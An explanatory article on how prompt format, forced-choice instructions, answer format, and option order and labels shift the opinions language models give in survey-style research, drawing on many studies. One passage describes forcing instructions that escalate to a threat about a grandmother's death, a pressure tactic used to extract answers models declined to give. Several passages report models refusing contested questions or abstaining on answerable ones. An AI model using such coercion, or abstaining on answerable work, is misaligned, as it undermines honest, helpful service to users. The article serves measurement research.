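# How prompt format changes the opinions language models give: plain questions, option descriptions and tables

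## One question, three presentations

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It can answer a question by repeatedly adding a likely continuation to the text a person gives it, which is called the prompt. The prompt format is the question's layout, the labels and order of the answer options, anything added to the options, and the instruction on how to answer. Changing the format of an opinion question can change the model's answer even when the subject stays the same. This is a problem for anyone who wants to report a model's opinions or compare them with people's opinions.

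*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of questions from "When was Netflix founded?", which has a right answer, to "What should I name my child?", which does not. In survey work, an item is one question together with its fixed answer options, and a subjective item is one about opinions, values or preferences, with no answer key. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a failure when a model switches options on a factual item after a rewording that keeps the meaning. On a subjective item, there is no way to tell which of the two answers was the mistake, so the paper checks only whether the answer stays the same.

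Here is a subjective item from medical ethics, in the barest form a model could receive it:

```
What should decide who gets a scarce treatment?

A. Need
B. Expected benefit
C. Lottery

Answer with one letter: A, B or C.
Answer:
```

Real institutions have used all three rules. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021), following the social theorist Jon Elster, gives organ transplantation as an example of treating the sickest first, and wartime triage as an example of treating those who will be best off afterwards. It also lists lotteries among the methods societies have used. Nobody has settled which rule to use, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites studies of kidney allocation in which individual responses were diverse and unstable.

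### From the prompt to an answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe what happens next in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. The program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token an index number, then swaps that number for a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. The network's layers process the vectors and produce a probability for every token that could follow. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special token that ends the response. With the prompt above, the token after "Answer:" should be A, B or C, so a single step largely determines the answer.

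The model processes the question and its formatting as one sequence of tokens, including letters, line breaks and punctuation, and its output probabilities depend on the whole sequence. Format can therefore affect the answer, but only experiments can show how much.

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.40, B 0.24 and C 0.16, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over other tokens, such as the first word of a sentence. A researcher can let the program sample, which means drawing the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the program draw less likely tokens more often, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one, here A. The researcher can instead skip the draw and divide each of the three probabilities by their sum, 0.80. This gives 50 percent for A (need), 30 percent for B (expected benefit) and 20 percent for C (lottery),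 so a single run yields the whole distribution. Researchers can also ask the model to write out a probability for each option, as in one of the methods in *Survey Response Generation* (2025).

Sampling noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. If a model picks "need" half the time, a batch of sixty runs will usually show a share between 38 and 62 percent. A ten-point gap between two formats, with sixty runs of each, could easily be noise. Kamal and colleagues avoid this noise by running everything at temperature 0, so any change in the answer must come from the prompt.

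Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave models fourteen choices between two patients who needed the same kidney, and repeated the set sixty times at temperature 1. The models' answers varied little. In one comparison, eight models chose the less popular patient in between 0.24 and 6.19 percent of responses, depending on the model, while human participants did so in 17.31 percent. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently models answer that prompt, but it doesn't establish a settled view, because they might answer differently if the same choice were presented in another format.

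Whether a model answers a question depends on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a model responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with a similar request about gravity. A base model might likewise continue the treatment question with a fourth option or a new question, so the prompt ends with "Answer:" to make a letter the most likely continuation. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on a large collection of instructions and responses, so it tends to follow instructions. Kamal and colleagues test only instruction-tuned models.

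### Why researchers put surveys to models

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish the practice of giving models opinion polls. Models were already offering views on contested subjects when users raised them. DeepMind's Sparrow, for instance, had opposed the death penalty. Santurkar and colleagues wanted to know whose views these were, and saw that opinion polls already provided most of what they needed to find out. A good poll has topics chosen by experts and wording that has been tested. Its multiple-choice questions fit easily into a prompt, and thousands of people have already answered them.

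OpinionQA is a dataset of 1,498 questions on subjects from guns to privacy, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. It draws on fifteen polls that the Pew Research Center conducted in the United States between 2017 and 2021. The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. To measure the models' default opinions, they prompted them with only the question and its lettered options, in the pollster's order. They then took the probability of each letter, set aside the option to refuse for separate analysis, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

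The study compared each model with the public by measuring how far the model's distribution of answers would have to shift to match the public's. Moving an answer from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts as a smaller shift than moving it to "not at all". By this measure, each of the 60 groups was closer to the US population as a whole than any of the models was.

Santurkar and colleagues note in a footnote that "LM opinions" is shorthand. They do not regard models as having opinions of their own, and treat the answers as reflections of the people involved in designing them. Knowing that format might matter, they repeated the analysis with other prompt templates and with the options in a different order, and reported that their results held up. This supports the broad finding but is weaker evidence about any single question, since an average over 1,498 questions can stay the same while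 individual answers shift in opposite directions.

OpinionQA is still in use. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), which examines how far models can stretch a survey budget by standing in for human respondents, takes 500 of its 3,041 questions from OpinionQA. CivAI has a more direct interest in the models' answers. Its public site, *AI Opinions*, compares 20 models on ethical and political questions because, CivAI says, AI systems already make decisions about hiring, finance and healthcare. A system that helps to rank patients, for example, will strike some balance between need and benefit even if no one has asked it about that choice.

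### Descriptions and a table

The plain prompt leaves much unspecified, including what "expected benefit" means. Suppose a treatment would raise one patient's health from 20 to 60 on a scale of 100, and another's from 70 to 90. If benefit means the size of the improvement, the treatment goes to the sicker patient, who is also in greater need, so options A and B agree. If it means being best off afterwards, the treatment goes to the healthier patient, and the options conflict.

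Medical ethics has many words like this. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, tested 11 models on 208 cases and found that all of them favoured actions the researchers had classed under "justice". That single label didn't show which kind of justice the models favoured, so the researchers had to split it into four rules: serving the greatest need, correcting disadvantage, dividing resources equally and maximising total benefit. The models mostly favoured equal division, often at the expense of need.

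The answer "lottery" is also ambiguous. Dickerson and colleagues offered models a coin flip between two patients as a way to express indecision, and the models rarely chose it. But someone who chooses a lottery as a general policy may not be undecided, and may think that every patient has an equal claim.

An option description is a phrase or sentence that says what choosing an option means. With one for each option, the item becomes:

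```
What should decide who gets a scarce treatment?

A. Need: The sickest patient gets the treatment.
B. Expected benefit: The patient whose health would improve most gets the treatment.
C. Lottery: Every patient has the same chance of getting the treatment.

Answer with one letter: A, B or C.
Answer:
```

The descriptions specify what each option means. "Benefit" now means improvement, and the lottery is a rule that gives equal chances. Another author could have described "expected benefit" differently, and that description would have been equally valid.

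The same material also fits into a table. Markdown is a plain-text notation in which vertical bars separate the columns of a table. A chat window may draw the result as a neat grid, but the model receives the characters themselves:

```
What should decide who gets a scarce treatment?

| Option | Description |
|---|---|
| A. Need | The sickest patient gets the treatment. |
| B. Expected benefit | The patient whose health would improve most gets the treatment. |
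| C. Lottery | Every patient has the same chance of getting the treatment. |

Answer with one letter: A, B or C.
Answer:
```

The table keeps the exact wording of the question, the three descriptions and the closing instruction. It also keeps the letters and order of the options, which can shift answers on their own. It adds bars, hyphens and two words in a header row, and removes the colons after the option names.

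### What "zero-shot" means here

Comparisons of these formats often call the plain question the "zero-shot" prompt, which can mislead because all three prompts above are zero-shot in the technical sense. Jurafsky and Martin define a zero-shot prompt as one without demonstrations, which are worked examples, each a different question with its answer, placed before the question the model has to answer. A sentence explaining what "need" means adds information but is not a demonstration, because it contains no answered question.

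The label "zero-shot" is informative when the alternatives contain examples. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) uses "zero-shot prompt" for a condition with no retrieved examples, and compares it with prompts that include other survey participants' answers. In a comparison of a plain question, one with option descriptions and a table, none of the prompts contains examples, so "zero-shot" is only a name for the plain question. "Plain zero-shot prompt" is clumsier than "zero-shot prompt" but harder to misread.

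### Why the table is not just a layout

The other, more serious source of confusion is that the three formats are nested. The described prompt contains everything in the plain one, and the table contains the descriptions. A researcher who compares the plain prompt with the table has therefore changed both the information given about the options and the arrangement of the text. If the answers differ, the researcher cannot tell which change was responsible.

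A little arithmetic makes the difficulty plain. Write P, D and T for the share of answers that favour need under the plain, described and tabular prompts. Then

T − P = (D − P) + (T − D).

The first bracket is the effect of adding descriptions, and the second is the effect of moving the described options into a table. Suppose the shares were 60 percent for the plain prompt, 45 percent with descriptions and 60 percent with the table. A researcher who ran only the plain prompt and the table would conclude that format made no difference, when in fact the descriptions had lowered the share by 15 points and the table had raised it by the same amount.

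Even with all three prompts, T − D measures the effect of a table only for options with descriptions. A table of bare options might have a different effect. Testing this requires a fourth prompt, as in a factorial design that varies content and layout separately.

Kamal and colleagues included a change in their tests only if it preserved the intended task. Their "format variation" covers changes to spacing, capital letters, separators and the arrangement of fields, among other things. Moving identical text into a table seems to fit that description, but adding a sentence specifying which of two meanings of "benefit" is intended arguably does not. A model that changes its answer after that addition may simply be answering a more precise question.

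Studies of this kind often change several features of a prompt at once, and careful ones report it. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compares a casual prompt with formal ones that resemble a survey record. The formal prompts also changed the grammatical perspective, so the paper calls the combined changes "formal survey-style prompts" and does not attribute the effect to formality alone. A later prompt was meant to differ from its counterpart only in addressing the model as "you", but the edit also changed the tense of the opening clause.

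## The plain question: how the model is told to answer and how the answer is read

Researchers use the plain prompt as the baseline for judging descriptions and tables, but even with the same question and options, its result can change with how the model is told to answer and how the reply is read. In the treatment example, the line "Answer with one letter: A, B or C" rules out "it depends" and any explanation, and lets the researcher read the answer from a single token.

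### Whether the model may decline

The treatment prompt contains a forced choice, which is an instruction that the model must pick one listed option and may not abstain. Researchers force choices because many models otherwise give no usable answer to a contested question, and some models decline far more often than others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked six AI systems about abortion while varying the user's apparent politics. GPT refused 7 percent of the time, and the other five refused between 76 and 100 percent. A ranking of the six by their views on abortion would be based on nearly all of GPT's responses but at most a quarter of any other system's. There is also no way to tell whether the answers a system gives resemble the ones it would have given if it hadn't refused.

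Forcing a choice fills that gap, but with answers the model might never have given otherwise. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, collected both kinds of answer from six current models on 220 contested questions, each with two opposing positions. In one condition, they told the model that it had to choose. In another, a user who leaned towards one side asked for help thinking the question through. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both gave that user no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies. When told to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4 percent. A researcher who saw only the advice would call both models neutral. The forced choices alone would make Muse look opinionated, without showing that it rarely gives users a verdict.

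Pradhan and colleagues have evidence that forced picks are not just an artefact of the demand for an answer, because the picks predict the slant of the advice a model gives in a separate conversation. When the user leaned against the side the model had picked under force, 46 percent of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16 percent when the user leaned the same way as the model. But these are averages over six models and five subject areas, and they don't show that any single pick reflects a real leaning, least of all a pick by a model like Sonnet, whose policy positions were mostly weak.

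A compromise is to add a fourth option, such as "D. Prefer not to answer". This seems to affect how many answers a researcher collects more than which way they lean. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) examines which kinds of source 13 models favour when two sources contradict each other. With "Can't be answered" added to the options, 11 of the 13 ranked the sources exactly as they had under forced choice. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, similarly found that when models did commit to an answer, their preferences were close to their preferences under forced choice. It also warns against treating frequent abstention as a sign that a model is unbiased.

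The abstention rate can also reflect a habit that a model picked up in training. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to factual questions that all had a correct answer. On one science test, 17 versions of small models chose the new option between 1.5 and 86.5 percent of the time. The version that chose it most often lost 49 points of accuracy, so it was abstaining on many questions that it could otherwise answer. Opinion items can't be checked this way because they have no correct answer. A model may pick "Prefer not to answer" on the treatment question because it rates the case for each rule as equally good, or because it picks that kind of option whenever one is offered.

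### Forcing an answer: the Political Compass experiments

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that the way a model is forced to choose affects its answers. The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to force a choice.

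The researchers then gave ten models each proposition and its four options without telling them to pick one, using temperature 0. A reply was valid if it chose exactly one option. Two Mistral models gave valid replies to 75.8 and 71.0 percent of the propositions, and three Llama 2 models to between 6.5 and 45.2 percent. Four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only one valid reply in total. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 included a disclaimer about having no opinions, 63 included arguments for both sides, 22 included arguments for one side and only 6 were outright refusals. Counting all invalid replies as "no answer" therefore discards some that leaned one way.

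Next they added four forcing instructions of increasing severity. The mildest was "Only answer with the label". The harshest was a threat that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. One Mistral model gave a valid answer every time. The GPT-3.5 versions did so at least 80.6 percent of the time, while the GPT-4 versions gave almost no valid answers whatever the threat. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped doing so once the instructions included threats. No single instruction would have produced a full set of answers from all ten models.

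For the two most compliant models, the researchers then reworded the opening question in ten ways. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". It contradicted itself like this on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. GPT-3.5's overall position was (−1.5, −1.9) under one wording and (−3.2, −4.4) under another, a bigger gap than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording.

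In the last experiment, the researchers gave the two models no answer options. They asked for free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition, and used GPT-4 to classify the results. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so at least one of the formats must push answers in a consistent direction, perhaps multiple choice towards agreement or free text towards disagreement.

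Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers test models in the setting they care about, vary the prompt, and make "local rather than global" claims. For example, a researcher could report that a model argues against the proposition when asked for a blog post, rather than that the model is left-wing.

The models in these experiments are several generations old, and the authors thought it plausible that later ones would be more stable. Newer work still supports the advice. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) repeats the Political Compass Test, scoring answers by the probabilities of the options, and finds that the phrasing of the instruction significantly shifted the results of all seven models with more than a billion parameters. For *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), researchers gave nine models the official booklets for 48 Swiss federal votes and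 a more abstract political questionnaire, and the models' positions depended on which of the two was used. Two of the models voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the referendums, whatever the political direction of the proposal, so their votes reflect a readiness to answer "no" more than political views.

### Letters, numbers, JSON and prose

A model that does choose can reply to the treatment question with "A", "Need", a number or a paragraph. Current prompts often set strict rules for the form of the reply. The one in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) accepts only an exact phrase, such as "Somewhat like me", and treats any extra character as an error. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) uses a number inside a tag. Its rating-scale prompt also includes a code for "don't know", but its multiple-choice prompt does not, so only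 the rating-scale questions give the model a way to abstain.

Researchers tend to pick the reply format that produces the fewest unusable replies. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, built software for giving psychological questionnaires to models and tested three instructions on five models. The first resembled the instructions a person would get, the second added guidance meant for language models, and the third also required the reply in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data in labelled fields. The share of replies that their rule-based checker could not match to an option fell from 1.99 percent with the first instruction to 1.53 percent with the second and 1.17 percent with the third, and no model refused under JSON. They adopted JSON for their experiments, which is sensible if the models give the same answers in JSON as in ordinary text, but the share of unmatched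 replies can't show whether they do.

Asking for an answer in JSON can change what a model says, and the change can differ between models. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) compared models' ordinary replies with their JSON replies to 31 short prompts that have no right answer, such as "Name a tree". The most popular answer stayed the same for 28 of the 31 prompts, but it tended to become more popular in JSON. For "Pick a word", the share of "serendipity" rose from 41 to 64 percent. Some individual models switched answers completely. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in ordinary text and always did in JSON. When asked for a fruit in ordinary text, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra both answered "mango" in all 20 runs. In JSON, Terra answered "apple" every time, while Fable 5 still answered "mango" in 19 of 20 runs. The part of a format's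 effect that differs from one model to another is called a model-by-format interaction, and it means that two models can agree in one format and disagree in another.

XML, which models also learn to answer in, narrowed the answers about as much as JSON did. Two other data formats had no reliable effect over the whole set of prompts, and square brackets made answers more varied. Structure alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and Parikh suspects that the cause is the training that teaches models to use software tools. It's less clear how far the result applies to survey items, because "Name a tree" has many acceptable answers while the treatment question has three, and because Parikh could distinguish the shift on the overall measure from noise in only six of the 44 models.

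*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway eight models in decisions that are supposed to follow rules. The stories shifted outcomes by 0.5 percent when the models replied in JSON and 0.8 percent when they replied in free text, and neither shift was distinguishable from zero. Perhaps the reply format made little difference because the rules had already determined the answers, whereas subjective questions have no such rules.

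Asking for a rating instead of a choice is a bigger change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a test that presented one proposition, that business model A is better than business model B, twenty times in each of three forms. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "No" when the options were yes and no, but leaned towards "Yes" on a five-point scale and on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers from o4-mini were fairly consistent across all three forms.

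The steps on a numerical scale also matter. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-14B predict how older Europeans would rate their chances of reaching a certain age or of working full-time after 63. Its predictions formed a fairly smooth distribution when it could give any number from 0 to 100, but bunched around a few values when it had to choose from 0, 10, 20 and so on. Only the version that allowed any number explained what 0 and 100 meant, which may account for part of the difference.

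Social scientists often use Likert scales, on which people rate how far they agree with a statement. To use one for the treatment question, a researcher has to split the question into three statements, one for each rule. Suppose a model rates need at 5 out of 5, expected benefit at 4 and the lottery at 2. Rescaling the ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1 gives 1, 0.75 and 0.25. Dividing each by their sum gives 50 percent for need, 37.5 percent for benefit and 12.5 percent for the lottery. In the multiple-choice version, the same model might pick need every time, giving 100, 0 and 0 percent. Need comes first in both versions, but the Likert figures suggest divided opinion, while the multiple-choice figures suggest absolute commitment to one rule.

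Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used this kind of conversion on 158 questions about gender from OpinionQA. They gave each question to three small models as multiple choice, as Likert ratings and as an open question, with ten runs per version. Mistral 7B's answers were the closest to the American public's in the multiple-choice and open versions and the furthest away on Likert ratings. Gemma 12B showed the reverse pattern. On a separate test of gender stereotypes, Mistral was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in open answers.

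All three models' answers looked more like the public's on Likert ratings, but Merzlyakova and colleagues attribute part of this to averaging separate ratings, which spreads the answers out. They also point out that models giving ratings don't have to choose between options, which arguably makes the task a different one. Their models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and they present the results as evidence that format effects exist, without claiming that larger models would show effects of the same size.

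Relationships between answers may hold even when a change in answer format alters the answers themselves. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either chose one of three ways of handling emotions at work or rated all three. In both versions, more conscientious characters were less inclined to express their genuine feelings. This is reassuring for someone comparing characters, but it doesn't help someone who wants to report what share of answers favoured each strategy.

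### Reading the first token or the whole reply

The researcher still has to turn the reply into data. One method, which Santurkar and colleagues used for OpinionQA, takes the probabilities of the option letters at the first token and ignores everything else. In the other, the researcher lets the model finish its reply and then works out which option it chose. If every reply consisted of one letter, the two methods would agree apart from sampling noise.

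Instruction-tuned models often begin in some other way. Suppose the first token of the reply to the treatment question is "A" with probability 0.20, "B" with 0.16 and "C" with 0.04. With probability 0.35 it is "I", the start of "I don't have personal views on this". With the remaining 0.25 it is "The", the start of an explanation, and four in five of those explanations end by recommending expected benefit, the rest need. Assume too that a reply which opens with a letter sticks to it. The two readings then come out as follows:

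| Answer | First-token reading | Text reading |
|---|---|---|
| A. Need | 50% | 25% |
| B. Expected benefit | 40% | 36% |
| C. Lottery | 10% | 4% |
| Refusal | left out | 35% |

In the first-token reading, which rescales the probabilities over the three letters, need comes first. In the text reading, which also counts the explanations, expected benefit comes first, with refusals close behind. The two readings differ more sharply at temperature 0. The most likely letter is A, but the most likely token is "I", so the model refuses every time while a researcher using the first-token reading records a vote for need. That reading could also miscount "A lottery would be fairest", which may begin with the same token as a vote for option A.

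Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's likeliest first letter differs from the option its full reply selects. They gave six instruction-tuned models 414 opinion questions from OpinionQA, with the options in ten different orders. The mismatch rate reached 66.2 percent for the smallest Llama 2 model and fell to 13.3 percent for the largest. Refusals accounted for much of the mismatch, and the smallest model refused up to 51.4 percent of the time. Santurkar and colleagues had reported few refusals, but they tested other models and read only the first token.

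Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start with a single letter, reduced the mismatch for most models but did not remove it. A sample meant only to show the answer format biased the largest Llama 2 model's first letter toward the answer in the sample. The sample used dummy text and ended in "Answer: C", and C was then the model's most likely first letter about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32.1 percent under the strictest plain instruction. The full replies were spread more evenly over the options.

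Opinion questions have no correct answers, so they can't show directly whether the first token or the text is the better reading when the two disagree. Questions with an answer key offer a hint. In a companion study, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave models a standard knowledge test. Gemma 7B scored 30.2 percent by its first tokens and 50.8 percent by its text, so the first-token reading missed much of what the model could do. Its text answers also changed less when the researchers introduced typos or reordered the options, which suggests that some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. For a Mistral model that nearly always began with a letter, the two readings were about equally stable.

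First-token reading remains common, partly because it takes little compute. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) uses it for the Political Compass Test, averaged over two option orders. But some companies don't release token probabilities for their models, so researchers mix methods within one study. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses probabilities where they are available and ten sampled replies elsewhere. Ten replies leave a lot of sampling noise. *Political Plasticity* (2026) also takes ten samples from GPT-5 mini and nano, but at the maximum temperature, which could by itself make these two models look less decided than the others.

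*Survey Response Generation* compares eight ways of getting an answer, using ten open-weight models and 32 million simulated responses. The models had to predict how particular Americans and Germans had answered political surveys. The researchers varied whether the options had letters and whether their order was reversed, then measured agreement between the variants on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 with a method that let the model output only a valid option inside JSON, and 0.76 with free text that the same model then classified. For the smallest models, no method exceeded 0.34. The restricted JSON method also predicted real people's answers best on most of the surveys. This supports using it to simulate respondents, but doesn't show that it measures a model's own opinions more accurately, because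 there are no human answers to check those against.

The same study found that predictions for whole groups were most accurate when the model wrote out a percentage for each option. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also uses this method, because token probabilities tend to concentrate on a few answers far more than human opinion does. The percentages are harder to interpret when the model is asked for its own views. Pradhan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models are poor at describing how their own answers are distributed, so a model that writes "need: 45 percent" may choose "need" in far more or far fewer than 45 out of 100 runs.

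## The order and labels of the options

All three versions of the treatment question put need first and gave it the letter A. If a model tends to choose the first option (position bias) or the option labelled A (label bias), its answers will look like support for treating the sickest patient. A single prompt can't reveal either bias, because a model that really favoured need would also answer A.

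Different studies have found position bias in models towards the first option, the last and the next to last. On a scale that runs from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", a bias towards the first option would look like strong agreement, and a bias towards the next to last like mild disagreement. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites research showing that people's moral judgements also shift with the order of the scenarios, and treats it as unsettled whether such effects are larger in models. The study presents each pair of scenarios in both orders, which it describes as standard practice.

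### Swapping the order and averaging

Suppose the treatment question has only two options, need and expected benefit. A model picks need 70 percent of the time when it comes first and 40 percent when it comes second. A researcher who used only the first order would report a majority for need, and one who used only the second would report a majority for expected benefit. Swap-and-average uses both orders. If p₁ is the rate for need in first place and p₂ the rate in second place, then

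order-averaged rate = (p₁ + p₂) / 2 = (70 + 40) / 2 = 55 percent

position effect = p₁ − p₂ = 70 − 40 = 30 points.

The 55 percent estimates how often the model would choose need if position had no effect. Nobody can check this directly, because every prompt has to list the options in some order. The estimate assumes that being listed first helps both options equally. If being listed first added 30 points to need but nothing to expected benefit, the rate without a position effect would be 40 percent.

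The assumption is also doubtful when one of the rates is close to 0 or 100 percent. First place can't add much to a rate that is already near 100 percent, so it may be more realistic to assume that position shifts the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of picking need to the chance of not picking it. If the two rates were 98 and 60 percent, their average would be 79 percent, but the midpoint in log-odds would correspond to about 90 percent. For 70 and 40 percent, the two methods give almost the same answer.

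Two models can have the same average across both option orders but respond to the order very differently. A model that always picks the first option chooses "need" 50 percent of the time overall, and so does a model that picks "need" half the time in either order. The position effect is 100 points for the first model and zero for the second, so researchers should report it alongside the average.

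*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* shows how much option order can matter when comparing models. Before any extra training, its model chose the left-leaning option on 61 percent of questions when the right-leaning option came first, and on 78 percent when the left-leaning option did. After training on economically right-leaning material, the figures were 23 and 62 percent. With the right-leaning option always first, the training would seem to have moved the model 38 points to the right, but the average shift across both orders was 27 points. Another version, trained on balanced material, had nearly equal rates of 61 and 58 percent. Swapping the options still changed its choice on 14 percent of the questions, but most of those changes cancelled out in the overall rates.

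Testing two orders is not enough for lists of three or more options, because reversing three options leaves the middle one in place. Three rotations would put each treatment rule in each position once, while a full test would need six orders. Five options have 120 possible orders. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) tested all 120 in eight languages, with letters or numbers as labels and three different prompt endings, for a total of 5,760 prompts per question. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of more than thirty models, gave its most common answer on an average of only 59 percent of these prompts, although the change of language may account for some of the variation.

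*Stance Drift* (2026) calls running every order of the options impractical, and suggests keeping the usual order from "agree" to "disagree" because real questionnaires use it. Reversing the scale changed one of its summary measures only from 0.570 to 0.584. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that models' answers to an opinion survey varied greatly with the direction of the scale. Keeping the usual order is reasonable for studying how a model would fill in an ordinary questionnaire, but it doesn't show whether the model would give the same opinion if the scale were reversed.

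### What remained of the census answers

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, showed that averaging over the order of the options can leave little pattern in a model's answers. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau conducts every year, and used first-token reading. The questions ask for facts about a person, such as their sex, whether they have health insurance and whether they gave birth in the past year. A model has no such facts to report, so the researchers tested whether its answers were distributed like those of the US population.

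Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, while most answer "no" to the one about giving birth. Each base model's answers, however, were about equally spread out on both questions. The spread depended more on the model than on the question, so the researchers suspected that the models were responding to the order and labels of the options.

A-bias is the average probability that a model chooses the letter A over all orders of the options, minus the probability expected by chance. On a question with two options, an unbiased model scores 0 and a model that always answers A scores 0.5. Every model tested had a substantial A-bias, and many of the smaller ones chose A almost every time. GPT-2 could appear to represent a mostly female or mostly male population, depending on which answer to the question about sex came first.

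Averaged over option orders, the base models' answers gave each option nearly the same probability on every question. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but this didn't generally bring them closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest of all the models, but on 19 of the 25 questions its answers were still nearer to an even split than to the census.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpinionQA, which suggests another explanation for Santurkar and colleagues' finding that base models' opinions were most like those of people who were lower-income, moderate, or Protestant or Catholic. These groups' answers were also the closest to an even split across the options, so a model that chose at random would seem to represent them best. Many of the models Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested are now very old, so their near-random answers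 don't show how current systems answer, but a model can still resemble some group just because it answers nearly at random.

### Separating labels from positions

If A always labels the first option, a researcher can't tell whether a model favours A or first place. Averaging over orders can offset both, but finding out which is responsible requires moving them separately. The two-option treatment question has four layouts:

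| First line | Second line | What has changed for need |
|---|---|---|
| A. Need | B. Expected benefit | Nothing (original) |
| B. Need | A. Expected benefit | Its label |
| B. Expected benefit | A. Need | Its position |
| A. Expected benefit | B. Need | Both |

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomised letters and positions separately for the base models, label bias was more common than position bias. They suspected that models favoured A because it is often the first word of an English sentence. To test this, they replaced the label B with I, which begins sentences even more often, and the small models switched to favouring I. They then used letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, as labels. Label bias became somewhat less common, but position bias grew substantially.

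A label bias can also be mistaken for a moral preference. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined a study by Takemoto in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The original prompts called the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2", and Llama 2 7B chose Case 1 slightly more often. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of its valid answers were "(B)", and its apparent preferences about whom to save almost entirely reversed.

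The cause was an imbalance in the scenarios. Case 1 was the pro-pet answer in 6,278 of the 8,317 scenarios that offered a choice between pets and humans. A model that always answered "Case 1", regardless of who was in the road, would appear to favour pets 75 percent of the time. If it always gave the second label instead, it would appear to favour humans just as often.

Oh and Demberg generated new scenarios in which each kind of outcome was equally likely to come first or second. One version of the model OLMo chose Case 2 in 99 percent of these scenarios but showed almost no preference on most of the moral dimensions, as expected if it was ignoring the content. Even with the balanced scenarios, changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" altered 20 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's choices and between 36 and 53 percent of those of three smaller models. Some of these changes are probably sampling noise,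 because the researchers sampled at temperature 0.6.

Oh and Demberg's results for Mistral 7B show why it helps to move labels and positions separately. Swapping only the labels changed 10 percent of the model's choices, while swapping the scenarios, which changed both the position and the label of each, changed 78 percent. A preference for a position fits these figures better than a preference for a particular label, which was Oh and Demberg's interpretation. If the choices had depended mainly on the label, swapping the labels alone should have changed most of them.

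In more recent work on opinion questions, *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,235 questions from OpinionQA and gave each one five reworded answer scales, six option orders and four label formats. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open-weight models. The base models favoured early options and sometimes took opposite sides on the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variance in responses by about half, but that still leaves plenty of room for format to affect an answer.

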